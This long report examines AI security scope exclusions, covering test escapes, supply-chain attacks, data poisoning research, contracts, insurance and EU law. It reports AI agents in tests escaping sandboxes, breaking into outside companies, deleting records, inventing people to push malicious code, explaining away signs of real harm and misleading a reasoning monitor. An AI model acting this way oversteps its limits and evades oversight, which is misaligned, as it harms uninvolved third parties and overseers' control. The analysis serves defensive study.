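Irregular noted that the real site lacked several common security practices, which made it easy to break into. That may be true of many small businesses, including the electronics shop, but having weak passwords doesn't mean a business has agreed to take part in a test.

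### A strong wall and an open door

The two failures call for different remedies. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the models got out by exploiting flaws that nobody knew about. A developer can't check for such flaws in advance, so it needs several independent barriers and someone watching for failures. At Irregular, the models used network access that had been left open. Checking the network before each test would have prevented those incidents, however capable the model was.

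But capability explains only the first time OpenAI's models got out. By July, the company had evidence that its isolation had failed and that agents were communicating, but it resumed testing without connecting the two. From late May onwards, its failure was more like Irregular's than the sophistication of the attack suggests.

### Anthropic's first reading and its second

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models had been told to capture a flag and wrongly told that they were offline, so they arguably had reason to treat what they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it realized that its target was real.

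In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this because it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the internet was real, and had acted recklessly, pursuing the task even when it could cause harm.

The evidence against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the computer outputs it had seen during the incident, without the preceding history. The copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic also restarted the model partway through the incident with clearer signs that it wasn't in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

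Opus 4.7 had less reason to be confused, since it recognized that its target was a real company. But it assumed the company was part of the exercise and carried on, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

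Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened in a properly sealed environment, so the operational explanation still holds. But closing the connection would solve the problem only if the cause were entirely operational. If a model tends to explain away signs that it has left the test, the tester can't rely on the model's judgment as a second barrier, and the environment has to be sealed more reliably.

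The same reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In testing, Anthropic's new tools for reading a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's claim that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behavior.

Anthropic's first search had also missed some tests with internet access and a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found these in August while gathering records for METR, which brought the total to seven runs. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

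### A British test with the internet left on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, deliberately gave agents internet access in its test so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. So Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth.

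In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade a real maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on alert people. Those people had not agreed to act as a safeguard for a government test.

The agents had a list of networks they could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. Nobody had told them what they could do with the internet connection. AISI thought such instructions might be unnecessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, but other agents misbehaved even when they had all the instructions they needed.

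AISI accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

### What the testers put back in scope

Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its security and had moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy work. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. For these, the company had largely relied on the test environment's configuration as its only layer of defense.

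It has now withdrawn that exclusion. Outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must follow several new practices:

- Keep tests offline by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision, before the real test begins.
- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

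Anthropic also wants prompts to contain instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access". This change fits the evidence. If the network is actually open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to think that everything it sees is simulated.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In its technical report, OpenAI also revises the threat model, saying that organizations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction and should never treat any single control as fully robust. AISI will require a reason for internet access each time and will design tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its remit.

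All of them can still run tests with safeguards off, and they are right to keep that option. However, Irregular argues that cutting off the internet makes a test less realistic, so it may understate what a model could do for a real attacker. A developer that trusts such a result might release the model with weak filters, and the public would bear that risk instead. AISI is building detailed controls over which sites an agent can reach, which should keep tests more realistic than a complete ban would.

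The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Anthropic has agreed to give METR a much broader scope than OpenAI allowed, with eight weeks, which the two can extend, and access to records from outside the periods when the incidents happened.

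### Contained tests and the five questions

There is a clear reason for switching off safeguards, and outsiders can check it. The assumption of containment is harder to defend, and the three cases failed in different ways. AISI knew what it had left open and why. Anthropic and Irregular had never settled whether the test was online, so the assumption existed only as a sentence in a prompt. The research model spent a long time checking that sentence and wrongly concluded that someone had built a copy of the entire internet.

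None of the outsiders knew they were at risk. Hugging Face could defend itself because it had a security team, but two of the organizations in Anthropic's cases didn't know there was anything to defend against. The testers had far better means to prevent the harm, including the power to end a run.

The three organizations differed a lot in how soon they noticed their incidents. AISI's general security monitoring caught the activity three days after it began, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic found its January incident in August.

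The environments also differed in how hard they were to escape. Irregular's had no barrier to the internet, so its exclusion was a bad choice for any model. OpenAI's exclusion was probably reasonable for earlier models, which would have struggled to find new flaws in professional software. It became less reasonable as models improved, and nobody had set a skill level at which to review it.

Such a trigger would have been easy to find, because these tests measure how well a model breaks into computers. A high score is also evidence that the model might be able to break out of the computers the tester runs it on.

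## Third-party models, packages and data

With only two companies involved, Anthropic and Irregular each left it to the other to check an internet connection. An ordinary AI product has many more suppliers. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI changes security risks in critical infrastructure, counts everything needed to build and run a system as part of its supply chain, from data labeling to update channels.

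### What comes in from outside

Suppose the electronics shop hires a small software firm to build its next chatbot. The firm downloads a free base model and adds a file that someone else trained to make it better at customer service. It then connects the model to the shop's order records and to a delivery company.

| Part from outside | Who could inspect it | Who tends to assume somebody has |
|---|---|---|
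| Base model | The developer that trained it | Everyone who downloads or rents it |
| Fine-tuned additions, which change how the base model behaves | Whoever trained them | The software firm, if it relies on safety tests of the base model alone |
| Model files | Anyone with a scanner | The software firm, if it trusts the download site |
| Code packages | Anyone, when the source is public | Most users, because the package is popular |
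| Training data | The developer and its data suppliers | The model's users, and the developer when it buys data |
| Connected services | The company that runs each service | The shop, if it thinks the software firm vetted them |

The shop's customers depend on all six and can't inspect any of them.

Many connected services use the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for linking AI to other systems. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the standard. By late November, developers had released fixes for the five flaws the firm had made public, but not for many of the others. The researchers didn't report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic published the standard, but other companies wrote the faulty programs, so the shop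 can learn little about the program it is installing from the standard's reputation.

### Model files that run code

Loading a model can run an attacker's code, even though the model's weights are only numbers. Many model files use pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include calling a function that runs commands on the computer. These commands run as the file loads, before anyone uses the model. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* includes among its threats a file that gives an attacker remote control of the machine as soon as it loads. In 2024 the security company JFrog found such a model on Hugging Face.

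Each project in the chain leaves this risk to the next. Python's documentation warns programmers never to unpickle data they don't trust. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, adopted pickle and so took on the same risk. Its security policy tells users that models are programs, so running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code and should be done in a sandbox.

Hugging Face scans uploaded files and promotes safetensors, a format that can't contain executable code. Its security policy for Transformers, its library for running models, still makes users responsible for checking any code that comes with a model. The library runs that code only if the programmer turns on the "trust_remote_code" setting, but the instructions on many model pages include the line that turns it on.

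If the software firm copies that line, the shop gets a working chatbot and no sign that anyone made a security decision. All these projects stated their exclusions, but wrote them for programmers. The shopkeeper has no reason to read PyTorch's security policy, and the customers whose addresses are stored on the machine won't have heard of PyTorch.

PyTorch has a fair reason for its policy, since a toolkit that can run any program can't reliably distinguish a malicious one from a useful one. It has also made the risk harder to take by accident. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, its loading function has by default accepted only weights and a few other safe types of data. A few months later, PyTorch disclosed that attackers could bypass the weights-only mode in earlier versions. Because it had offered that mode as safe, it treated the bypass as a vulnerability in PyTorch, even though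 it had left users responsible for code in untrusted files.

Scanners are a weaker protection. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had missed, partly because their makers had compressed the files in an unusual way.

### Poisoned training data

A safe file format doesn't help if a model's weights are compromised. An attacker who plants text in its training data can give the model a backdoor, and the file will still pass every check for hidden code.

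*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) measured how much text an attacker needs to poison a model. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred tokens (fragments of words) of gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

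The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

When the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs is fixed, adding more clean data gives a developer no protection. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker needs to control some percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. At 0.1%, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

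The experiment doesn't show that anyone can plant a useful backdoor in a leading model. Gibberish is easy to notice and of little use to most attackers. The researchers didn't know whether the pattern would hold for much larger models, or for subtler behavior such as writing insecure code. When they fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But further training on clean data could weaken a backdoor, and developers do a lot of further training.

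An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set, which can be cheap. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that someone could have taken control of 0.01% of two large image datasets for $60 by buying expired web addresses that the datasets still pointed to.

Only the developer can filter the training data, and even Anthropic couldn't definitively rule out poisoning in Claude Opus 4.6. Schwarz had no access to the data, and so had little choice but to leave poisoning out of scope.

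### The LiteLLM attack

Malicious code packages are a more immediate problem. LiteLLM is a free library that connects programs to AI services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for passwords and access keys and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Claude Mythos 5 also published a malicious package on PyPI during a test.

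LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a tool it used to scan its software for security problems. Attackers had compromised Trivy and apparently used stolen credentials to publish packages under LiteLLM's name. They uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, so the malicious code never appeared in LiteLLM's public source code. A software firm could have reviewed all of that source code, found nothing wrong, and still installed the malicious version.

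The accounts differ on how far it spread. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked the packages. LiteLLM puts the time at about 40 minutes, and Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) links to an analysis that counts 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Neither count measures the number of victims, because an automated system may download the same package many times a day.

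Most of these installations probably involved no decision to trust the new version. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs fetched whatever version was latest. Many people also got LiteLLM through other software, such as a framework for building agents. The analysis that Willison cites found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. LiteLLM's official ready-to-run image fixed its versions, and the attack didn't affect its users.

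One victim was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and videos of contractors talking to its AI systems. Mercor did not answer questions about those claims.

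The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that a class action affects more than 40,000 people. By late April there were at least seven such suits. The machine-written summary in OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists biometric data and screenshots among the contractors' exposed information. Contractors can't change their faces the way Mercor can change a stolen password. Few of them could have known that working for Mercor also meant depending on LiteLLM and Trivy.

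PyPI recommends two precautions that take little effort. A lock file records the exact version and checksum of every package, so the installer won't pick up a new release. A *cooldown* makes the installer ignore any package newer than, for example, three days. Either would have stopped an automatic installation of the malicious LiteLLM, which PyPI blocked within hours.

A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises combining it with a tool that looks for them. A cooldown only works if somebody examines new packages during the wait. Concerned users sent PyPI 13 reports about LiteLLM, the first 79 minutes after the upload. If everyone waited three days, PyPI would have to rely more on the researchers who scan new packages on its behalf.

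### OpenAI's analytics supplier

A supplier can also expose data about an AI company's customers even if it provides no part of the company's models. OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to measure use of its developer website. On November 26, 2025, OpenAI reported that an attacker had got into Mixpanel's systems and exported a dataset containing names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers of people who used OpenAI's API. The dataset did not contain passwords, API keys, payment details or conversations.

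OpenAI stressed, correctly, that nobody had breached its own systems, but the customers had given their details to OpenAI, and many had probably never heard of Mixpanel. Mixpanel had discovered the intrusion on November 9 and sent OpenAI the affected data on November 25, so customers learned about it more than two weeks after Mixpanel did. OpenAI advised them to watch for phishing, which left customers with part of the remaining risk.

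OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began a wider security review of its vendors. It could have avoided most of this harm without inspecting Mixpanel, by not sending it users' names and email addresses. A service that measures how people use a website doesn't need them.

### How Cathedral got into Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, through other companies' sales, HR and IT software. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's program for outside researchers.

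Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of systems, which held some business contacts and basic account records. It said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day.

Cathedral's draft report describes this as a wake-up call for American companies, because flaws in ordinary business software were enough to endanger a very advanced company. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, had not fully followed the program's rules and had not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

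Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the *Washington Post*. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), he thought Cathedral had found a major problem. He thought outside applications connected to company systems were hard for everyone to manage, but that Anthropic could have done better.

Anthropic also said that Cathedral spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the suppliers' products. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* concludes that the 12 hours cover only the successful phase. This makes Cathedral's feat less impressive, but it doesn't make Anthropic look safer, because the attacker took the easier route, as with the shop's chatbot and its bribable staff. Anthropic's own software held for days, but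 its suppliers' software lasted less than 12 hours, so the suppliers' security determined how hard it was to get in. This is one attempt by one team, and the account of the failed phase comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic's security standard is mainly about model weights, which were safe. But salary and job-offer records would help someone choose an employee to bribe, so a break-in on the business side could make it easier to attack through insiders, which is out of scope.

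Neither company has publicly identified the suppliers or the flaws. Cathedral says it informed the suppliers, which is the responsible thing to do before they have fixed their products. Until then, the suppliers' other customers may be exposed to the same flaws and have no way to tell.

### What an inventory can check

One proposed remedy is an inventory of AI components, often called an AI bill of materials. Like a list of ingredients, it lets everyone see which products contain a component that turns out to be bad.

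*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* describes how a team at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory started with such a list and became less confident in it. The first version had ten categories of information about a model. Completing it by hand took too much work to do at scale, and many entries relied on publisher statements that nobody could verify. When the team tried the list on its own AI platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models, it found that the publisher had never released the information needed to answer many of the questions. The team recommended allowing the answer "Undisclosed by publisher", which makes the omission explicit.

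The team then replaced most of the form-filling with automated checks. In a demonstration on an open model, the checks blocked a file in an unsafe format and caught another in which the testers had changed a single byte. They were much worse at finding signs of unwanted training data. In a trial with only 30 samples, one probe scored 0.646, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper presents these probes as a way to decide what to examine further, not as proof that a model is free of such data.

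Only eight of the framework's 41 fields are mandatory, covering things such as the model's name, its checksums and the safety of its file format. Probes for backdoors are optional. A matching checksum shows that the software firm has the same file the publisher released, but that file may already contain a backdoor.

An up-to-date inventory of code packages would have helped after the LiteLLM attack, because it could have shown a company within minutes whether it had used either of the two bad versions. LiteLLM's notice includes programs that volunteers wrote to search a company's build records for those versions. But the inventory might not have listed Trivy, because Trivy was used to check the software and was not part of it. A list of a model's components would not have included Mixpanel or Anthropic's HR software either. The framework also omits tools, connectors and agents, where Alt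 Security found the flaws.

Inventories could still be useful to a regulator or an insurer. By comparing thousands of them, it could notice that many companies depend on the same component before an attacker does, which no single company's list would reveal. Thapa and colleagues warn that a compromised component can affect otherwise unrelated organizations. According to a summary in OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), the LiteLLM attack affected 434,000 software pipelines.

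### Why a small firm can't inspect a base model

The shop could reasonably say that none of this is its job. Contracts and laws may require it to check its components, but it can't interpret a model's weights, and the training data is usually unpublished. Searching for a backdoor by trial and error is also impractical. If the trigger is any sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and testing them at 1,000 a second would take about 32 years. The shop would also have to recognize the bad behavior when it appeared.

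Thapa and colleagues find a similar mismatch in critical infrastructure, where research often assumes that the defender can see inside the model, while operators have to use black-box models that their vendors control. In their hypothetical example, an attacker tampers with a document that an electricity company's AI assistant consults. The assistant then recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and the operator, short of time, accepts it. Inspecting the model wouldn't help because the attacker changed the document, not the model.

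The shop can limit what a bad model could do without knowing whether it has one. It can let the chatbot see only the order a customer is asking about, and keep it from issuing refunds or sending data to unfamiliar addresses. If a backdoor then activates, it affects one customer instead of all of them. These limits also protect against ordinary mistakes and prompt injection, so they are worth having even if nobody poisons a base model.

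### Suppliers and the five questions

The shop can reasonably leave the inside of a base model out of scope, as long as it says so and restricts what the model can reach. The developer is better placed to inspect the model, and poisoning a well-known model and waiting for the shop to adopt it is a slow way to steal a few addresses. However, the developer may not have agreed to do that inspection, since free models usually come with a license that disclaims responsibility for harm. The shop should reconsider the exclusion when it switches to a model from a less familiar source or gives the chatbot access to more records.

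Taking whatever version of a package is newest is much harder to defend. Users rarely state their assumption that the newest release is safe, and LiteLLM's maintainers couldn't guard against a release they didn't know about. The route is also easy for attackers, because one stolen credential gives them thousands of targets. The software firm can block most of this route with a lock file, so the argument that small firms lack the means doesn't apply.

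Anthropic's systems detected some of Cathedral's activity and the company acted within a day, but its suppliers' business software was easier to break into than its own products. It then disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed fixes. A large customer can do that and expect a prompt response, as OpenAI could with Mixpanel and Meta with Mercor. The shop has no such influence over the developer of its base model, which may not know that the shop exists.

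## Contracts, insurance and law

The electronics shop can't make the developer of its base model fix anything, but it might be able to make the developer pay when something goes wrong. That depends first on the contract between them. If the contract leaves the loss with the shop, an insurer may cover it. A few laws also override the contract. Contracts, insurance policies and laws all have their own exclusions.

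### What developers promise business customers

Suppose the shop goes back to renting its model. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic provides the model and its answers "as is", with no promise that they are accurate. Neither side can owe the other more than the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and neither owes anything for indirect losses such as lost profits or lost data. As far as the law allows, these limits apply to negligence and strict product liability, even for foreseeable damage.

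As an invented example, suppose the shop pays $200 a month and a fault in the developer's service exposes 5,000 customers' records. If putting this right costs $50 per customer, the bill is $250,000. The developer owes at most $2,400, less than 1% of the bill.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement had the same 12-month cap but lifted it for gross negligence and willful misconduct. ConductAtlas, a website that uses software to track companies' terms, found the cap again in a later version, dated January 1, 2026. Google Cloud limits its liability for products in preview to the lower of $25,000 and its normal cap, and tells customers not to use them for personal data. AI companies often release new features as previews, so a shop may get the least protection when it uses the newest ones.

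All three companies do accept one kind of risk through an *indemnity*, a promise to defend someone against another person's claim and pay what a court awards. If a publisher sues the shop because the chatbot copied a book, the developer will usually take over the case. Near the end of 2023, Anthropic began covering what its models produce, as Microsoft, Adobe, OpenAI, Google and others already did, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*.

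These indemnities are conditional. The conditions below come from Anthropic's terms, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), Google Cloud's list of covered services, and Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, which reproduces some of Google's wording.

| Developer | Some cases in which it won't defend the customer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The claim arises from combining the model with other technology, or from the customer's own inputs |
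| OpenAI | The customer or its users ignored or turned off relevant safety features, or the service was in beta |
| Google | The customer used a preview version or a free tier |

A chatbot connected to order records combines a model with other technology, so Anthropic's condition could affect the shop, though it excludes only claims that arise from the combination. None of the three indemnities covers a customer whose address leaks or whose house burns down. The developers took on the copyright risk, which depends heavily on training data that only they can inspect, and left most other risks with the businesses that use their models.

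### What customers promise in return

Anthropic's customers must judge whether the model's answers suit their purpose, and must warn their own users to check any facts. Under OpenAI's terms of November 13, 2026, users are responsible for what its agents do on their behalf and must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including reviewing what the agents do.

Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. A contract that holds users responsible for catching such commands doesn't help them do it.

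Customers also indemnify Anthropic. The shop has to defend Anthropic against outside claims related to the shop's inputs, which include whatever the shop's own customers type. Suppose a stranger tricks the chatbot into revealing a customer's address, and the customer sues Anthropic. The shop may have to pay for Anthropic's defense and any award. The shop is excused to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's fraud, willful misconduct, violation of law or breach of contract, but Anthropic's ordinary negligence isn't on that list. The 12-month cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so a shop that pays $2,400 a year could owe far more.

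In October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, Google similarly extended the customer's indemnity in its terms to include breaches involving AI agents.

### People who never signed

A contract binds only the parties to it. The owners of the 15 systems that ran Claude's malicious package during a test had not agreed to any terms with Anthropic, so no liability cap or arbitration clause limits what they can claim from the company. The Hugging Face break-in has led to a lawsuit, which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions in passing.

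But an outsider who sues for negligence generally has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, was careless, and caused a loss the law recognizes. They also have to know that something happened, and two of the organizations in Anthropic's incidents didn't know until Anthropic told them. A small business might spend more on lawyers than it had lost.

Contracts affect outsiders indirectly, because they determine whose money is available to pay claims. If an indemnity makes a small shop responsible for a large claim, the shop may go bankrupt before it reimburses the developer. If the developer is also liable to the outsider, it then has to pay the claim itself. If only the shop is liable, the outsider may get very little.

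### What insurers stopped covering in 2026

Many businesses expect insurance to cover the risks their contracts leave them with. A general liability policy pays when a company injures somebody or damages their property. Until recently, such policies usually didn't mention AI, so they may have covered AI-related harm by default, which insurers call *silent* cover.

Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy wordings for the American market, introduced three exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains that insurers had asked for them. Each insurer can choose whether to add them to a policy. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's own summary:

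| Wording | What it removes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

Suppose the shop's chatbot tells a customer that a swollen battery is safe to charge, and the customer's kitchen burns down. With CG 40 47 in its policy, the shop would probably have no cover. With CG 40 48 instead, the policy would still cover the fire, but it would not cover a claim that the chatbot had libeled a competitor. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, so the shop could lose its cover even if the chatbot was only one of several causes.

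The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans. It removes cover for claims over any use or development of AI. It also applies to claims over a policyholder's failure to spot material that someone else made with AI, so the shop could lose cover without using AI itself.

Insurers have a reasonable argument for these exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's, told Insurance Journal that without them an underwriter might refuse to cover a business at all. A shop is better off with a policy that excludes its chatbot than with no policy. Insurers also have little history on which to base prices. Insurance Journal cites a Gallagher study in which AI-related lawsuits rose 978% from 2021 to 2025, but most of the litigation so far is about issues such as copyright, privacy and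 discrimination, so insurers can learn little from it about risks such as kitchen fires.

It is unclear how many insurers have adopted the exclusions, and Lam didn't know in July. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects rapid adoption of some version of them, but she thinks some insurers will hold back to keep their policies attractive, or will charge extra to cover AI.

### The cover that has replaced it

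Some insurers now offer *affirmative* cover, which names AI as a risk they will pay for. *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* (Lerner, 2026) reported in April that the first notices of such cover had started to appear. Insurance Intel's *ISO Makes AI Excludable* describes AI liability moving from general policies to cyber insurance, professional cover for technology companies and separate AI policies. One early AI policy, which the Canadian company Armilla launched through Lloyd's of London in 2025, pays when a model performs worse than it did in an initial assessment.

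The law firm Fenwick compares this to cyber insurance. General policies at first covered hacking without mentioning it, then insurers excluded it and eventually sold separate policies for it. If AI follows the same path, a business that knows it has lost cover will be able to buy most of it back.

The battery fire also shows how a shop with two insurance policies can still be uninsured for a loss. Its general policy may exclude the fire because a chatbot contributed to it, and its cyber policy may exclude it because cyber policies often leave out physical injury and damage. If neither policy pays, the fire costs $300,000 and the shop has $40,000, then the customer or the customer's home insurer bears the remaining $260,000.

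An affirmative policy can give the buyer a reason to reduce the AI's risk, which a general policy rarely did, because the insurer has to examine the AI before it sets a price. If an insurer charged less for chatbots that can't see the whole customer database, the shop would have a reason to restrict its own. A blanket exclusion leaves the shop to bear the loss, which gives it a similar reason only if someone there has read the policy.

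### The EU's exemption for research

The EU's AI Act also has exclusions, including one for research, testing or development of AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". This exclusion makes sense if a model can't hurt anyone outside the laboratory until people outside can use it. But in 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems.

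The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, gained its powers on August 2. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, and that developers of the most powerful models had to answer extra questions. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests. One topic is whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

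The European Commission could open formal proceedings in December 2026 or delay them until January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the two companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during testing. The Act's text supports this reading. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

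The opposing argument is that the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its sale or use. That duty would mean much less if everything before a release were exempt. Stanciuc reports a similar theory from Bloomberg's sources, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The case for exemption is also weaker for any model that was already on the market when the company tested it, and strongest for one like Anthropic's internal research model.

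The main question is whether the duty to assess risk starts when a company begins building a model or only when it releases one. The Act's text supports both readings, and no court has ruled on it. Timing is also a problem because the reported incidents happened before August 2, although the duties had applied to new models for a year by then.

If the broad reading of the exemption prevails, a developer's legal duties under the Act will be lightest when it has switched off a model's safeguards. Other laws, including those against hacking, would still apply, but mostly only after damage has occurred.

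### The attackers Europe expects developers to stop

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety and security chapter a minimum standard of practice.

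Under this chapter, a developer sets a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defenses should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer should expect given what its models can do. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organization that works on AI policy, also lists protection against insiders among the measures a signatory needs. The chapter also treats a model as an insider threat if it sabotages its developer or tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems.

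So a signatory can't simply leave insiders out. That is awkward for Anthropic, which signed the Code but put sophisticated insiders out of scope in its August 2026 risk report. The exclusion may be compatible with the Code, because the security standard in Anthropic's own policy is separate from its Security Goal under the Code, and the company has controls on staff who can reach the weights. But a Security Goal with the same exclusion would be hard to reconcile with the Code.

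The Code doesn't name state attackers, so they are easier to leave out. A developer would still have to argue that it doesn't expect attacks from states, which is difficult for a company whose models can find new flaws in professional software. The Code sensibly exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little from stealing them.

Signatories also have to report serious incidents. According to the law firm BCLP, they have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A deadline does little good if the company hasn't noticed the breach, as happened in Anthropic's January incident.

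### Whether a maker can declare a component out of scope

EU member states have to apply a new Product Liability Directive to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software such as AI, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers can't use the kinds of contract term described above to limit or exclude this liability to an injured consumer.

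Suppose a shop sells a battery charger under its own brand, and the charger uses another company's AI model to decide when a battery is full. The model gets it wrong and a customer's home burns down. A company that puts its own brand on a product counts as its manufacturer, so the customer can claim the full amount from the shop. If the model was defective and the shop had built it into the charger, the customer can also claim from the model's developer, and the two companies must divide the liability between themselves.

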